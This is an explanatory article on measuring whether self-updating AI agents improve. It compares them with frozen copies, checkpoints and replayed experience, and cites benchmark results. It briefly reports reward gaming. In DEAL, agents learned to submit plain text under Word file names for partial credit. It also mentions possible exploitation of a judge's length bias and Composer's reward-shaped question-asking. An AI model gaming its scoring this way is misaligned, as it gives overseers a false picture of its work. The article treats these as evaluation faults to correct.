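# Frozen-twin baselines and replayed experience for self-updating AI agents

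## Why a self-updating agent needs a copy to be compared with

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as running code, editing files, querying databases or using websites. Most agents start every task in the same state. In a self-updating agent (an updating agent, for short), what happens during one task changes the model's weights, which are the numbers set by training, or a memory stored outside the model, and the change carries over to the next task. Researchers study such systems under several names, including self-evolving agents, continual learning and test-time adaptation.

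*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) requires that a self-evolving agent's changes come from its own experience and persist, so that its later behaviour differs. A model that follows an instruction for one conversation and then loses it would not count. Agents that meet both conditions are already in commercial use. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, trains its Composer model on how users respond to the model's work, and can release a new version as often as every five hours (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*).

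When a self-updating agent is in use, comparing its current performance with its past performance can give the wrong answer about whether the updates help. The comparison can sometimes make harmful updates look helpful, or helpful ones look harmful. Explaining why requires being precise about what changes and when.

### The agent's state and its update rule

Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience*, give a notation that fits most of the field. Tasks x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on arrive one at a time. Just before task xₜ the agent's state is a pair (θₜ₋₁, Mₜ₋₁). Here θ stands for the weights and M for everything the agent stores outside them: notes, records of past attempts, written procedures (usually called skills) and settings. The agent works through the task and then receives feedback on the result. The history Hₜ collects every task so far,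 with its starting conditions, the agent's actions and observations, and the feedback. An update rule U turns the old state and the history into the new state:

(θₜ, Mₜ) = U(θₜ₋₁, Mₜ₋₁, Hₜ)

Suppose a data-analysis agent reports revenue a hundred times too high because it mistook a column of cents for dollars. The user complains, and the agent writes itself a note about the column. The note is in Mₜ but not in Mₜ₋₁, so it cannot affect the score on task t and can help on task t + 1 at the earliest.

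The update rule U can give different results from the same inputs. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which studies agents that update memory and skills while the weights stay fixed, adds a random term to its version of the rule. Two identical agents can therefore do the same tasks and end up with different notes. An agent with no updates stays at (θ₀, M₀) however many tasks it handles.

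### Weight updates and memory updates

The rule can change either part of the state without changing the other. When it changes only M, the model stays the same, and the agent behaves differently because it has something new to read before it acts. When it changes only θ, the agent reads nothing new but responds differently to the same input. Some systems change both. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn over long periods, counts all three cases as continual learning.

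A note requires no training and is ready for the next task. But notes take up some of the limited text that a model can read at once, and reading them takes extra computation on every task. Weight updates take up none of that space, but they take a lot of computation to make, and an update that helps with one task can hurt on others. Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) describe and measure these trade-offs in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, using a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 109 tasks in four settings: a code repository, a suite of apps, a simulated laboratory and a financial database. They scored each task before the agent learned from it.

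The frozen model succeeded on 28.8% of attempts. Updating the weights with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at one task and makes the better ones more likely, raised this to 37.0%. Updating only the memory, by keeping earlier attempts in the model's context, raised it to 49.4% with the best policy for choosing what to keep. Combining the two raised it to 51.6%. Updating the weights by self-distillation instead resulted in 27.1%, slightly below the frozen model.

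Tan and colleagues found nearly the opposite ranking. On a stream of 1,800 AI-research tasks, their best weight-updating method beat the frozen agent by an average of 10.66 points, and a simpler weight-updating method beat it by 5.63. A memory method that retrieves past successes gained 2.49 points, and one that writes skills lost 1.07. On 2,000 office tasks, the best weight-updating method gained 4.54 points and the retrieval method gained 0.92, while the simpler weight-updating method lost 0.44 and the skill-writing method lost 6.50.

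Stream length may explain part of the disagreement. Mirtaheri and colleagues used streams of only 21 to 44 tasks, and on the longest, GRPO alone roughly matched memory (33.1% against 32.7%). The memory methods also differed, and Tan and colleagues found that small models often fail to read the skills stored for them. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, compared a range of methods on sequences of tasks and concluded that different kinds of change in the world need different kinds of update. A result about updating agents is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether θ or M changed.

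The distinction also matters for testing. An evaluator can delete one note from M and run the task again. A lesson in θ isn't stored as a separate item that can be deleted, so evaluators usually go back to an earlier copy of the whole model.

### Early scores against late scores

Suppose an agent handles 200 data-analysis requests and updates itself after each one. It gets 60% of the first hundred right and 55% of the second hundred. The agent seems to have got worse, and a manager who saw only these two numbers might well switch the updates off.

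A drop of that size could be due to luck, because with a hundred independent requests in each half, the standard error of the difference is about 7 points. Monitoring the score continuously makes false alarms more likely unless the statistics account for the repeated checks. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) tested a common monitoring procedure that repeats a significance test on a rolling window at each new observation. The procedure raised a false alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed. Even if the agent's 60% and 55% were exact, they would not show that the agent got worse, because other things besides its state can differ between request 1 and request 200.

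The requests themselves may get harder. In *Continual Learning Bench*, a benchmark open to any learning method (the systems tested relied on memory and context), Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) point out that rising scores reliably indicate learning when all the tasks are equally difficult, but that in practice they are not. Some web benchmarks run roughly from easy to hard, and real work changes too. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent on writing and data analysis rose from about 10% to 20%. The estimated value of the average session, based on what the work would cost on a freelance marketplace, rose by 27%. An agent whose success rate stayed the same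 over those months would have been doing a different mix of work by the end.

Users may also change, which can raise scores. In its March Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation, and about 4 points more likely after controlling for the task, model, type of use and country. Their work also called for more education. These users may have improved with practice, or early adopters may have differed from the start and those who got poor results may have left. The data compare different users at one moment, so they can't show which explanation is right. An operator's scores could therefore rise with θ and M unchanged, either because customers become more experienced or because less successful customers leave.

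The agent's environment can also change. In one task in *Continual Learning Bench*, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database, earning a higher reward for using fewer exploratory queries. Halfway through, a migration renames tables and reformats columns, and part of what the agent has learned becomes outdated. Websites change too. *TimeWarp* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) uses six versions of each of three sites, modelled on different eras of web design, and keeps the tasks and data identical across versions so that any shift in scores must come from the site. Agents that work from screenshots were vulnerable to the changes, and agents that read the page as text became brittle after being fine-tuned on a single version. That training took place before the test, but the result suggests how an agent that updates its weights in use could come to depend on a site's current layout.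 Memory carries a similar risk, and *SkillShift-Bench* (2026) directly tests whether a web agent can still recall a procedure that used to work after a site changes, match its steps to the new page and carry them out.

Finally, the scoring may drift. Many evaluators grade an agent's work with a second language model, called an LLM judge, which can also be upgraded. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, stress that a score can change even when the graded answers stay the same. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports that 59% of the proposals ranked in the top 30% changed when the judge was upgraded from Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2, with the same prompts and threshold. Evaluators can't apply a standard correction either. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compares five pairs of successive judge versions on student essays and finds that severity shifted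 in all five, with the direction and size varying even within one model family.

Li's remedy is to have the current judge regrade, at regular intervals, a fixed set of items that humans have already graded. Since the items and the human grades never change, any change in the judge's grades must come from the judge. The method recognised a real version change as judge drift in all 60 test runs. But if the judge has held steady and scores have still fallen, the fixed items cannot show whether the agent got worse or the requests got harder.

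### The same requests with a frozen copy

Suppose someone had copied the data-analysis agent before request 1, switched off the copy's updates and given it the same 200 requests. The same judge grades both sets of answers at the same time. The copy, or frozen twin, gets 60% of the first hundred right and 45% of the second hundred.

| | Requests 1–100 | Requests 101–200 | All 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
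| Updating agent | 60% | 55% | 57.5% |
| Frozen copy | 60% | 45% | 52.5% |
| Gain, in points | 0 | 10 | 5 |

The gain is the updating agent's score minus the frozen copy's score on the same tasks. Without updates, performance would have dropped by 15 points. The updates recovered 10 of those points, so the agent's own score fell by 5. The manager who switched the updates off would have made things worse. The updates did not cause the poor results on the second hundred, but these figures are not enough to tell whether the cause was harder requests, a changed database or a stricter judge.

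The opposite error is also possible. If the updating agent had gone from 60% to 70% while its frozen copy went from 60% to 75%, the record would look like steady progress, even though the updates had left the agent 5 points worse off over the second hundred than it would have been without them. Lin and colleagues correct for this even where task difficulty cannot drift. They test memory-updating agents on the same held-out trading episodes at several points in a stream, and still subtract any change in a baseline agent that never updates.

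The 5-point average also obscures the timing, since the whole gain came late. *EvoLink-Bench* (2026), which compares evolving and frozen versions of agents that keep persistent state between tasks, reports a larger difference between overall and final results. One agent beat its frozen version by only 1.23 points over all turns but by 13.27 on the final test tasks. Another was 0.88 points ahead over all turns and 0.95 behind at the end. Each version of an agent had only 30 final tasks, so the second agent's results may be noise. The 13-point gap is less likely to be noise, though it also comes from a small sample.

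Grading both copies at once removes a shift that affects both sets of answers equally, but it does not fix every fault in a judge. After the Mistral-Small upgrade, the new judge gave 93% of proposals the same score. With a judge like that, the measured gain would be near zero whatever the updates had done. A bias towards longer answers is harder to spot. Yang and colleagues found that stronger judges still have this bias, though less than weaker ones do, so an updating agent that learned to write longer answers could outscore its frozen copy without doing better work.

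Besides running a frozen copy, evaluators save and test copies of the agent as it updates, to find out when a gain appeared. They also replay logged experience, in another order or to another copy, to find out how much depended on how one run happened to go. An agent's actions shape what it experiences next, which complicates all of these methods. At one point, Jackson and colleagues report, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because its reward didn't penalize it for code it hadn't written. Users reply differently to a question than to an edit, and Cursor trains the next version on those replies. Likewise, some of the data-analysis agent's second hundred requests will have been follow-ups to its own earlier answers, and the frozen copy, working alone, might never have received them.

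## The frozen twin and the gain it measures

In the data-analysis example, the updating agent beat its frozen copy by 5 points. To conclude that the updates caused those 5 points, an evaluator needs three premises:

1. The two copies start out identical, with the same weights, memory, tools and surrounding software.
2. Both copies receive the same inputs.
3. After the start, the copies differ only in that one of them updates itself.

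If all three hold, only the updates or chance can explain a difference in score. Language models choose their words partly at random, so identical copies often score differently on a single task. Any conclusion about the updates therefore applies to average scores over many tasks and repeated runs. The twin matters because one agent can't do task 150 both with and without its first 149 updates. The twin's score estimates what the updated agent would have scored without them.

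A benchmark with a fixed list of tasks can give both copies the same inputs, but this is much harder when an agent's actions affect what it is asked next. The other two premises can fail even in a benchmark.

### Starting from the same agent

A language model acts through a harness, the software that builds its prompts, runs its tool calls and manages its memory. Two agents with the same model but different harnesses can score very differently before either has learned anything.

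Results from Continual Learning Bench (CL-Bench) give an idea of how much the harness alone can affect an agent's score. Asawa and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 in three harnesses: Claude Code, a plain one that keeps the full conversation history, and one with a notepad that the model edits. They also ran each harness statelessly, with nothing carried over from one problem to the next. On a task about predicting patients' survival, subtracting the reported gains from the totals gives stateless scores of 0.81 for Claude Code, 0.58 for the plain harness and −1.58 for the notepad. On 19 software bugs the order was reversed, with 5.9 for Claude Code, 7.1 for the plain harness and 7.9 for the notepad. Each stateless figure comes from a single run, so some of the spread is luck. Still, an evaluator who compared the notepad agent with a stateless agent in the plain harness could easily mistake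 a difference between harnesses for learning. CL-Bench avoids this by comparing every system with its own twin, which has the same harness but no accumulated state.

Sometimes the updating agent needs parts that the baseline lacks. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested an agent that learns by writing rules into an external memory while its weights stay fixed. They work for the company that makes the memory system. Their agent handles 97 banking tasks, each a conversation with a simulated customer, and passes a task if the bank's database ends up in the right state. Both the agent and the baseline can search about 700 policy documents. Only the memory agent has four tools for searching, writing, extending and rating memories, and a reminder to check its memory before it responds and reread any verified rule before taking an important action. That reminder might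 make the agent more careful than the baseline even when its memory is empty.

Tablan and colleagues therefore checked whether the agents performed equally well at the start. Each agent attempted all 97 tasks once per round for four rounds. With Mistral Large as the model, the baseline passed 6 tasks in the first round. A memory agent that was told only whether it had succeeded passed 5, and one that received the correct actions after each failure passed 9. By the fourth round, the memory agents passed 14 and 23 respectively, while the baseline stayed at an average of about 6. With Claude Sonnet 5, the baseline passed 22 tasks in the first round, and the agent with corrections passed 26, rising to 48 in the fourth.

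The first-round check is fairly weak. With so few passes, a gap of about six tasks could arise by chance, so the check could have missed a modest effect from the extra tools and the reminder. The memory also filled up during the round, so an agent reaching its last task could already read lessons from most of the other tasks. The later rise from 9 passes to 23 is better evidence, because the tools and the reminder were the same in every round and can't by themselves explain it.

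The twin and the updating agent may also run on different models without the evaluator knowing. An evaluator who uses a commercial model over the internet cannot inspect its weights, so if the provider replaces the model after the twin has run and before the updating agent runs, the effect of the replacement will look like learning. Evaluators can reduce this risk by requesting a fixed version, where the provider offers one, and by running the two copies at the same time.

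### Extra text, attempts and computation

Updating brings extra text, tool calls and computation as well as lessons. Whether the effect of these extra resources should count as part of the gain depends on what the evaluator wants to know. An operator deciding whether to leave updating on needs to know the combined effect, and can weigh it against the resources used. A researcher who wants to know whether the agent learned from experience also needs to know what the same resources would have achieved without any learning.

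Self-rewarded exploration, the weight-updating method that did best in the tests by Tan and colleagues, takes a lot of work. The agent does a task once and delivers the result, and a simulated user returns a score and a comment. The system then restores the task's original files and has the agent try the task seven more times without seeing the comment. A frozen copy of the original model reads the delivered work and the user's comment, writes a marking scheme, and uses it to score the seven new attempts. Training makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. That average excludes the user's score because the frozen copy tends to mark more generously than the user.

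A frozen agent could also make seven attempts at each task and deliver the one it marked highest. Tan and colleagues analysed 100 groups of seven attempts by Gemma 4 E4B, the small model they trained. A randomly chosen attempt scored 29.93 out of 100 on average, while the one the model marked highest, using a marking scheme based only on the task, scored 44.06. This 14-point gain requires no update and is larger than the 10.66 points by which self-rewarded exploration beat the frozen agent over the stream of AI-research tasks, though the two figures come from different measurements. A user would have to wait for the seven attempts, whereas an agent using self-rewarded exploration makes them after delivering the work.

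A compute-matched control gives the comparison agent the same computing budget as the agent under test. Tan and colleagues matched compute between their learning methods. Over 1,800 tasks, self-rewarded exploration used 192.5 GPU-hours, while REINFORCE++, a simpler form of reinforcement learning that trains on the one delivered attempt, used 144.2. When they doubled the REINFORCE++ updates to match the GPU-hours, its score on held-out tasks, which the agent never learns from, rose from 36.95 to 38.40. Self-rewarded exploration scored 41.22. A self-distillation method that trained on the same number of extra attempts as self-rewarded exploration scored 26.10. So extra computation doesn't explain why self-rewarded exploration did better than the other learners.

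None of these controls gave the additional computation to the frozen agent, which scored 21.30. It is therefore unclear how much of the 20-point difference the frozen agent could have made up by using more computation on each task.

A matched control for a memory agent could give the twin the same amount of irrelevant text in its prompt and the same number of tool calls. Asawa and colleagues instead report costs, and higher spending did not reliably bring a higher gain. ACE, which maintains a playbook of lessons, cost $62.80 for a full run and had a normalised gain of 8.6%, while Gemini 3 Flash with the full conversation history cost $7.60 and had a normalised gain of 16.4%. Because these are different systems, the figures do not show how any one twin would have performed with a larger budget.

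A test's design can also make it hard to separate learning from the effect of extra attempts. *Continual Learning Exam* mainly compares agents that may submit their work once with agents that receive feedback after a failure and may submit again. The second chance raised the share of levels passed by a median of 5.3 percentage points across 17 configurations. But the agents keep their memory and skills in both conditions, so neither is a frozen twin, and even an agent that learned nothing lasting could pass some levels on a second try.

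### Calculating the gain

For task t, Asawa and colleagues write the gain in terms of rewards, r:

gₜ = rₜ(updating) − rₜ(twin)

In the database task, an agent that answers correctly scores 1 minus the fraction of its 15 allowed queries that it used, and a wrong answer scores 0. If the updating agent answers correctly after 3 queries, it scores 1 − 3/15 = 0.8. If the twin needs 9 queries, it scores 0.4, so the gain on that question is 0.4. The evaluators add up the gains over all 40 questions. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 scored 22.05 in total and its twin scored 8.20, a gain of 13.85.

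Totals like these can't be averaged across the benchmark, because the poker task counts winnings and the survival task counts bits of information. Asawa and colleagues therefore divide the gain by the twin's distance from the maximum, a measure that has also been used in research on physics teaching. Writing r̄ for an average reward:

normalised gain = (r̄(updating) − r̄(twin)) / (r_max − r̄(twin))

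The highest possible total on the database task is 40, so the twin fell 31.80 short. The updates closed 13.85 of that gap, which is a normalised gain of 43.6%.

The division makes a given gain look larger when the twin scores higher. In the sales-forecasting task, which has a maximum total of 12, two systems gained almost the same amount:

| System | Twin | Updating agent | Gain | Normalised gain |
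|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with a notepad | 3.16 | 8.11 | 4.95 | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with full history | 5.18 | 10.02 | 4.84 | 71% |

Gemini gained slightly more but has the lower normalised figure, because its twin started further from the maximum. This may be fair if the last few points are the hardest to win, but using the formula means assuming that they are. The effect is extreme close to the maximum. A gain of 0.05 counts as 5.6% if the twin scored 0.10 out of 1, and as 50% if it scored 0.90. Losses are magnified in the same way. An agent that scores 0.70 when its twin scored 0.90 has a normalised gain of −200%. Normalised gain cannot exceed 100% but has no fixed lower limit, so one bad result can dominate an average.

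In DEAL, the set of office and AI-research tasks that they built, Tan and colleagues leave out the division. All their scores run from 0 to 1, and they average the difference over the whole stream of T tasks:

J = (1/T) Σₜ E[uₜ(updating) − uₜ(frozen)]

Here uₜ is the score on task t, and E is the average over the random choices of both agents. Suppose the updating agent scores 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8 on four tasks, and the frozen agent scores 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.4. The differences are 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4, so J is 0.2, or 20 points. This is half the gain on the last task.

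Neither formula corrects for an agent that learns to exploit a fault in the scoring, such as a judge's bias towards long answers. DEAL had another such fault, in tasks that require a Word document or a spreadsheet. Tan and colleagues found that the simulated user could give partial credit for plain text saved under a Word file name, and that agents increasingly submitted such files during training. The final version of the test gives an invalid file a score of zero.

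An evaluator can also overstate a gain by using the twin's results to choose the tasks. The Mistral agent that received corrections solved 22 of the 84 banking tasks that the baseline had failed in all four rounds. The baseline's score on those tasks is zero by definition, but it would probably have solved a few of them in another four rounds. The same selection biases the comparison against the memory agents on the 13 tasks that the baseline had solved at least once, of which they solved 10 or 11. Tablan and colleagues judge that chance could explain those losses.

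The fairer comparison uses all 97 tasks. The baseline succeeded on 6.4% of attempts, the agent that learned only from pass or fail on 10.3%, and the agent with corrections on 17.0%. The 95% interval for the gain from corrections is 5.7 to 15.7 points, though it comes from one run of each agent. The benchmark's strictest measure counts a task only if the agent passes it in all four rounds. All three agents scored 3.1% on this measure, which doesn't show the gain because an agent that fails a task, learns the answer and then passes three times gets no credit.

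### Which copy to freeze

Papers use terms such as "stateless", "no-memory" and "frozen base" for copies that are not always equivalent. In DEAL, the twin keeps its starting weights and memory, (θ₀, M₀), throughout the stream, so the gain is the effect of everything the agent has learned since the start.

In CL-Bench, the twin starts each problem with nothing from the earlier ones. If the agent began with an empty memory and its weights never change, wiping its memory makes it identical to a twin frozen at the start. But if the agent began with useful notes, a full wipe deletes them, and the twin will be weaker than the original agent. If the weights have changed, wiping the memory leaves those changes in place, and the gain measures only what memory adds to the updated model. The wipe also has to cover files, because agents can store what they learn there. In CL-Bench's sales task, for example,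 they can save code and trained forecasting models in a workspace that persists between rounds.

An evaluator can also freeze a copy at a recent checkpoint. Suppose that, on the same set of tasks, the original agent scores 60%, last week's copy 75% and the current agent 70%. The current agent is 10 points better than the original but 5 points worse than it was last week. An operator who looks only at the 10-point gain will keep the latest updates, although going back a week would be better. A company with frequent releases, such as Cursor, constantly has to decide whether to keep its latest updates, but rarely whether to stop updating altogether.

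CL-Bench also compares every system with one external reference, a stateless GPT-5.4. The result is its normalised reward:

normalised reward = (r̄(updating) − r̄(reference)) / (r_max − r̄(reference))

Normalised reward helps someone choose between complete systems, and a system's score does not change when the benchmark adds new competitors. But a strong model can score high without learning anything.

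*Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents* (Huang and Ma, 2026) compares six learning methods with one stateless reference for each combination of model and task. The gain is each method's score minus the reference score, so on a given task, methods that share a model rank the same by gain as by score. Any advantage from a method's harness also counts as gain.

| Comparison copy | Question it answers | Used by |
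|---|---|---|
| Frozen at the start | Have all the updates so far helped? | Tan and colleagues |
| Wiped before each task | Does what the agent carries between tasks help? | Asawa and colleagues |
| Frozen at a recent checkpoint | Have the latest updates helped? | Operators deciding whether to undo an update |
| One external reference model | Which complete system performs best? | Asawa and colleagues, for normalised reward |

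### What CL-Bench found

Asawa and colleagues published CL-Bench in June 2026. It has 301 problems in six domains: fixing software bugs, finding free radio channels, estimating patients' survival, querying a database, playing poker and forecasting sales. Within each domain the problems share hidden structure that an agent can discover, such as an opponent's betting habits. The evaluators tested twelve systems, none of which updated its weights. They ran Codex once on each task and the other eleven systems five times.

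Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full conversation history and no dedicated memory system did best, with a normalised gain of 25.4% and a normalised reward of 22.3%. But its gain varied widely between tasks. Calculated separately for each task, it was 71% on sales forecasting, 7% on patient survival and 3% on poker. Sales forecasting accounts for nearly half of the overall gain.

The same model with a notepad had a normalised gain of 18.2% but a normalised reward of only 3.5%. Almost all of the gap comes from the survival task, where a score of zero means doing no better than predicting the study's average survival for every group of patients. The notepad agent scored −0.78 and its twin −1.58. Both are poor results, but the improvement counts as a normalised gain of 16%. The stateless GPT-5.4 scored 0.99 on the same task, so the notepad agent's normalised reward was −79%. On the other five tasks,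 normalised gain averages 19% and normalised reward 20%.

Poker shows the opposite problem. The notepad agent won 115 big blinds (the game's standard unit of betting) over 120 hands, while its twin won 317. Its notes, or the way it used them, reduced its winnings by nearly two-thirds. Yet its normalised reward was only −2%, because that measure compares it with the stateless GPT-5.4, which is a weaker player than the twin and won 134. Someone who saw only that comparison would think the agent was an average poker player and have no reason to suspect that learning had made it so much worse.

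The margins of error that CL-Bench reports for the gain are probably too narrow. Asawa and colleagues ran each twin once because the order of the problems can't affect an agent that remembers nothing, but the twin's answers still vary by chance. On each task, they report the same error for the gain as for the reward, which treats the twin's score as exact. Huang and Ma describe their reference as the average of five stateless runs, which would be an improvement. But on the two models that both teams tested, five of the six reference scores match the earlier single-run figures to within rounding, so the improvement may apply only to the other two models.

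The newer results, from October 2026, are similar in size. Huang and Ma built a memory system that adds facts to the agent's notes as soon as the environment directly confirms them, but holds back generalisations until there is further evidence. Its average normalised gain was between 20.1% and 23.9% on four models, and it was the highest of the six methods tested on each model. Poker again went badly for one model. With Gemini 3 Flash, every method scored between 0.69 and 1.19 big blinds per hand below the stateless reference.

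### What DEAL found about weight updates

DEAL (Tan and colleagues, November 2026) is the most detailed frozen-twin comparison for weight updates. It also lists a 934-task benchmark built for MetaClaw, an agent that can change both its weights and its harness, but it does not test MetaClaw.

They also tested each agent's final state on 200 held-out tasks from the same domain. The table shows these results next to the stream gains given earlier, both in points above or below the frozen agent. The model is Gemma 4 E4B in both cases.

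| Method | What it changes | Research: stream | Research: held-out | Office: stream | Office: held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarded exploration | Weights | +10.66 | +19.92 | +4.54 | +6.57 |
| REINFORCE++ | Weights | +5.63 | +15.65 | −0.44 | +4.30 |
| CASCADE (retrieves past successes) | Memory | +2.49 | +3.63 | +0.92 | +5.35 |
| EvoSkill (writes skills) | Memory | −1.07 | +5.60 | −6.50 | +0.66 |

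Every method did better on the held-out tasks than one would expect from its average during the stream. For the weight-updating methods, a likely reason is that the stream average includes the early tasks, while the held-out score measures only the final state. An operator who judged REINFORCE++ by its average on the office stream would conclude that it had no benefit, even though its final state scored 4 points above the frozen agent on the held-out tasks.

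That explanation fits EvoSkill less well, which fell behind the frozen agent over the office stream but finished slightly ahead on the held-out tasks. The memory methods' live scores levelled off early or got worse, so a late improvement is unlikely to explain this. The held-out tasks may suit EvoSkill better, since Tan and colleagues selected them for quality.

The held-out gains also depend on how similar the new tasks are to the old ones. Self-rewarded exploration gained almost 20 points on held-out research tasks, but only 3.2 points on AARRI-Bench, a separate set of 80 research tasks. The held-out tasks come from the same construction process as the stream and have the same kind of marking scheme. AARRI-Bench uses automatic tests instead of a language-model judge. Part of the 20 points may reflect skill at DEAL's kind of task or at satisfying its judge, though AARRI-Bench may just be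 harder to improve on.

Training on one kind of work can damage a model's other abilities, so Tan and colleagues gave the models seven standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, coding and following instructions. The original model averaged 52.91. Models trained with self-rewarded exploration averaged 52.87 after the office tasks and about 55.2 after the research tasks, while those trained with REINFORCE++ averaged 52.98 and 52.97. Scores on individual tests moved in both directions. After self-rewarded exploration on the office tasks, the model's score on a mathematics competition fell from 48.33 to 45.83, and its score on a science test rose from 55.05 to 56.06.

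The memory methods have the same general score as the original model only because their weights had not changed and the tests ran without their memories. Finding out whether the stored cases and skills would distract the model from unrelated work would require running the same seven tests with the memory switched on.

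## Saving checkpoints and testing them at intervals

DEAL's held-out scores measure only each agent's final state, so they cannot show when a gain appeared or whether the agent was better earlier. An evaluator can find out by saving copies of the agent, called checkpoints, at several points in the stream and giving each one the same tests.

### What a checkpoint must contain

A snapshot used only for testing must include everything that affects how the agent acts: its weights, memory, skills, prompts and tools, with all their settings. *SEAGym* (Zheng, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that can update everything except the model, so its snapshots cover the whole harness, including any project files. The snapshot must also identify the model, because the same notes can help one model and not another. When Lin and colleagues gave three models the same trading skills, written by a fourth,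 the skills raised their scores by 0.03, 0.27 and 1.96.

A copy that has to keep learning also needs the optimiser state. For Adam, a common training algorithm, this includes running averages of recent gradients (which indicate how to change each weight), used to set the size of the next step. An agent restored without these averages will give the same answers at first but learn differently from later questions. Some agents also keep old examples only for training. ENGRAM, a system that updates both weights and memory, keeps them in an archive that the agent cannot search while it works (Yang, Li and colleagues, *ENGRAM*, 2026), so copying only the searchable memory would leave them out. An exact restart also requires the agent's position in the stream and the state of its random number generators.

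If the agent is partway through a task, the checkpoint has to include its environment. A coding agent usually works in a sandbox, an isolated computer with its own files and running programs. An evaluator must restore the files and programs together, as Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) explain in *DeltaBox*. Restoring only the files may leave a running program holding the contents of a file that no longer exists, while restoring only the programs leaves them working on files that have since changed. DeltaBox saves both together and records only what has changed since the last checkpoint. Saving takes about 11 milliseconds and restoring about 2.

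Saving between actions can be simpler. *TenonAgent* (2026) lists conditions under which a system can rebuild a sandbox from saved files alone: the conversation and task progress are stored outside the sandbox, every action runs as a fresh process, anything later actions need is in designated folders, and all processes have ended. If a task depends on a background server, TenonAgent keeps the sandbox alive instead.

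Checkpoints do not include the outside world. *Agent libOS* (2026), a runtime system for self-evolving agents, leaves the state of external services out of its checkpoints, and restoring an old checkpoint does not erase the record of what the agent did to those services. If an agent sends an email and is then restored to an earlier checkpoint, the email remains sent, and the agent could send it again.

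### Why tests need read-only copies

Learning from a test changes the agent that the evaluator set out to measure. If the agent writes a note after each test question, its next score will partly reflect practice on the test. Zheng and colleagues therefore keep validation and test tasks out of the material used to update the agent.

A test can change an agent's memories by using them, even if the agent never sees the results. The skill library in *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) deletes its least-used skills when space runs out, so a test that retrieves a skill could save it from deletion. Two of the memory systems tested by Lin and colleagues lower the confidence assigned to a rule after it leads to a bad result, which makes the rule less likely to be used again.

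Each test should run on a copy of the checkpoint that cannot change the original and is deleted afterward. The copy should also have its own files, or the agent may later find answers from the test in a shared folder.

### Scores by checkpoint and test

Suppose an agent learns database work, then spreadsheets, then web forms. The evaluator saves it at the start and after each stage, and gives every checkpoint all three tests. These invented scores are percentages:

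| Checkpoint | Database test | Spreadsheet test | Web-form test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: start | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| 1: after database work | 70 | 38 | 20 |
| 2: after spreadsheets | 62 | 75 | 26 |
| 3: after web forms | 55 | 77 | 65 |

Write R(i, j) for the score at checkpoint i on test j, and T for the last checkpoint. Forgetting is the score just after the agent learned a subject minus its final score:

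forgetting on j = R(j, j) − R(T, j)

The agent forgot 70 − 55 = 15 points of database work and 75 − 77 = −2 points of spreadsheet work. The negative figure means it got slightly better at spreadsheets while learning web forms. *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning* (De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars, 2022) defines average forgetting as the mean over the earlier subjects, which is 6.5 points here. Backward transfer is the same quantity with the sign reversed, −6.5.

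Forward transfer is the improvement on a subject before the agent has studied it:

forward transfer to j = R(j − 1, j) − R(0, j)

Database work raised the spreadsheet score from 30 to 38, and the first two stages raised the web-form score from 20 to 26, so forward transfer averages 7 points.

A frozen twin's scores would stay at those in the top row, apart from chance variation. The updating agent lost 15 points on the database test after its peak but still finished 15 points above the twin. SEAGym's measure of forgetting compares the final agent with the original one and counts any improvement as zero, so it would give zero on this test, while the usual measure gives 15. Both measures are useful. *Estimating and Orthogonalizing Unknown Pre-training Gradients for Continual Fine-tuning* (2026) measures forgetting of newly taught tasks by the drop in performance since the model learned them,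 and forgetting of general knowledge it had from the start by the drop from the original model's performance.

A model can score lower on an old task and still have the knowledge it needs. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey, describes cases in which a fine-tuned model stops applying that knowledge but can recover.

Yu and colleagues tested agents that change their workflows, skills, weights or memory, and report forgetting in all four cases. To test changes to weights, they trained small models on the models' own correct answers to medical questions, first in anatomy, then biochemistry, then dentistry. Anatomy scores fell during the later stages. A penalty on changing the weights that mattered most for earlier subjects raised the smaller model's final anatomy score from 29.4% to 30.5%. Protection had a larger effect for workflows. After adapting to complex customer-service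 tasks, agents instructed to preserve their earlier behaviour solved 52.8% of simple tasks, compared with 41.8% for agents without those instructions. These final scores show how much protection helped, but measuring how much each agent forgot would also require its score before the later stages.

The evaluator can also record resource use in the same table. *SEA-Eval* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared two agents that learn through memory and found success rates between 85% and 96.7%. When the agents repeated a task, one cut its use of tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) by about 68%, while the other's barely fell. Success rates alone would not have shown most of that difference.

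### EvoPathBench

Lin and colleagues released EvoPathBench in September 2026 to track individual abilities across a series of updates. Its agents update only their memory or skills, and they trade in a simulated market built from real trading records.

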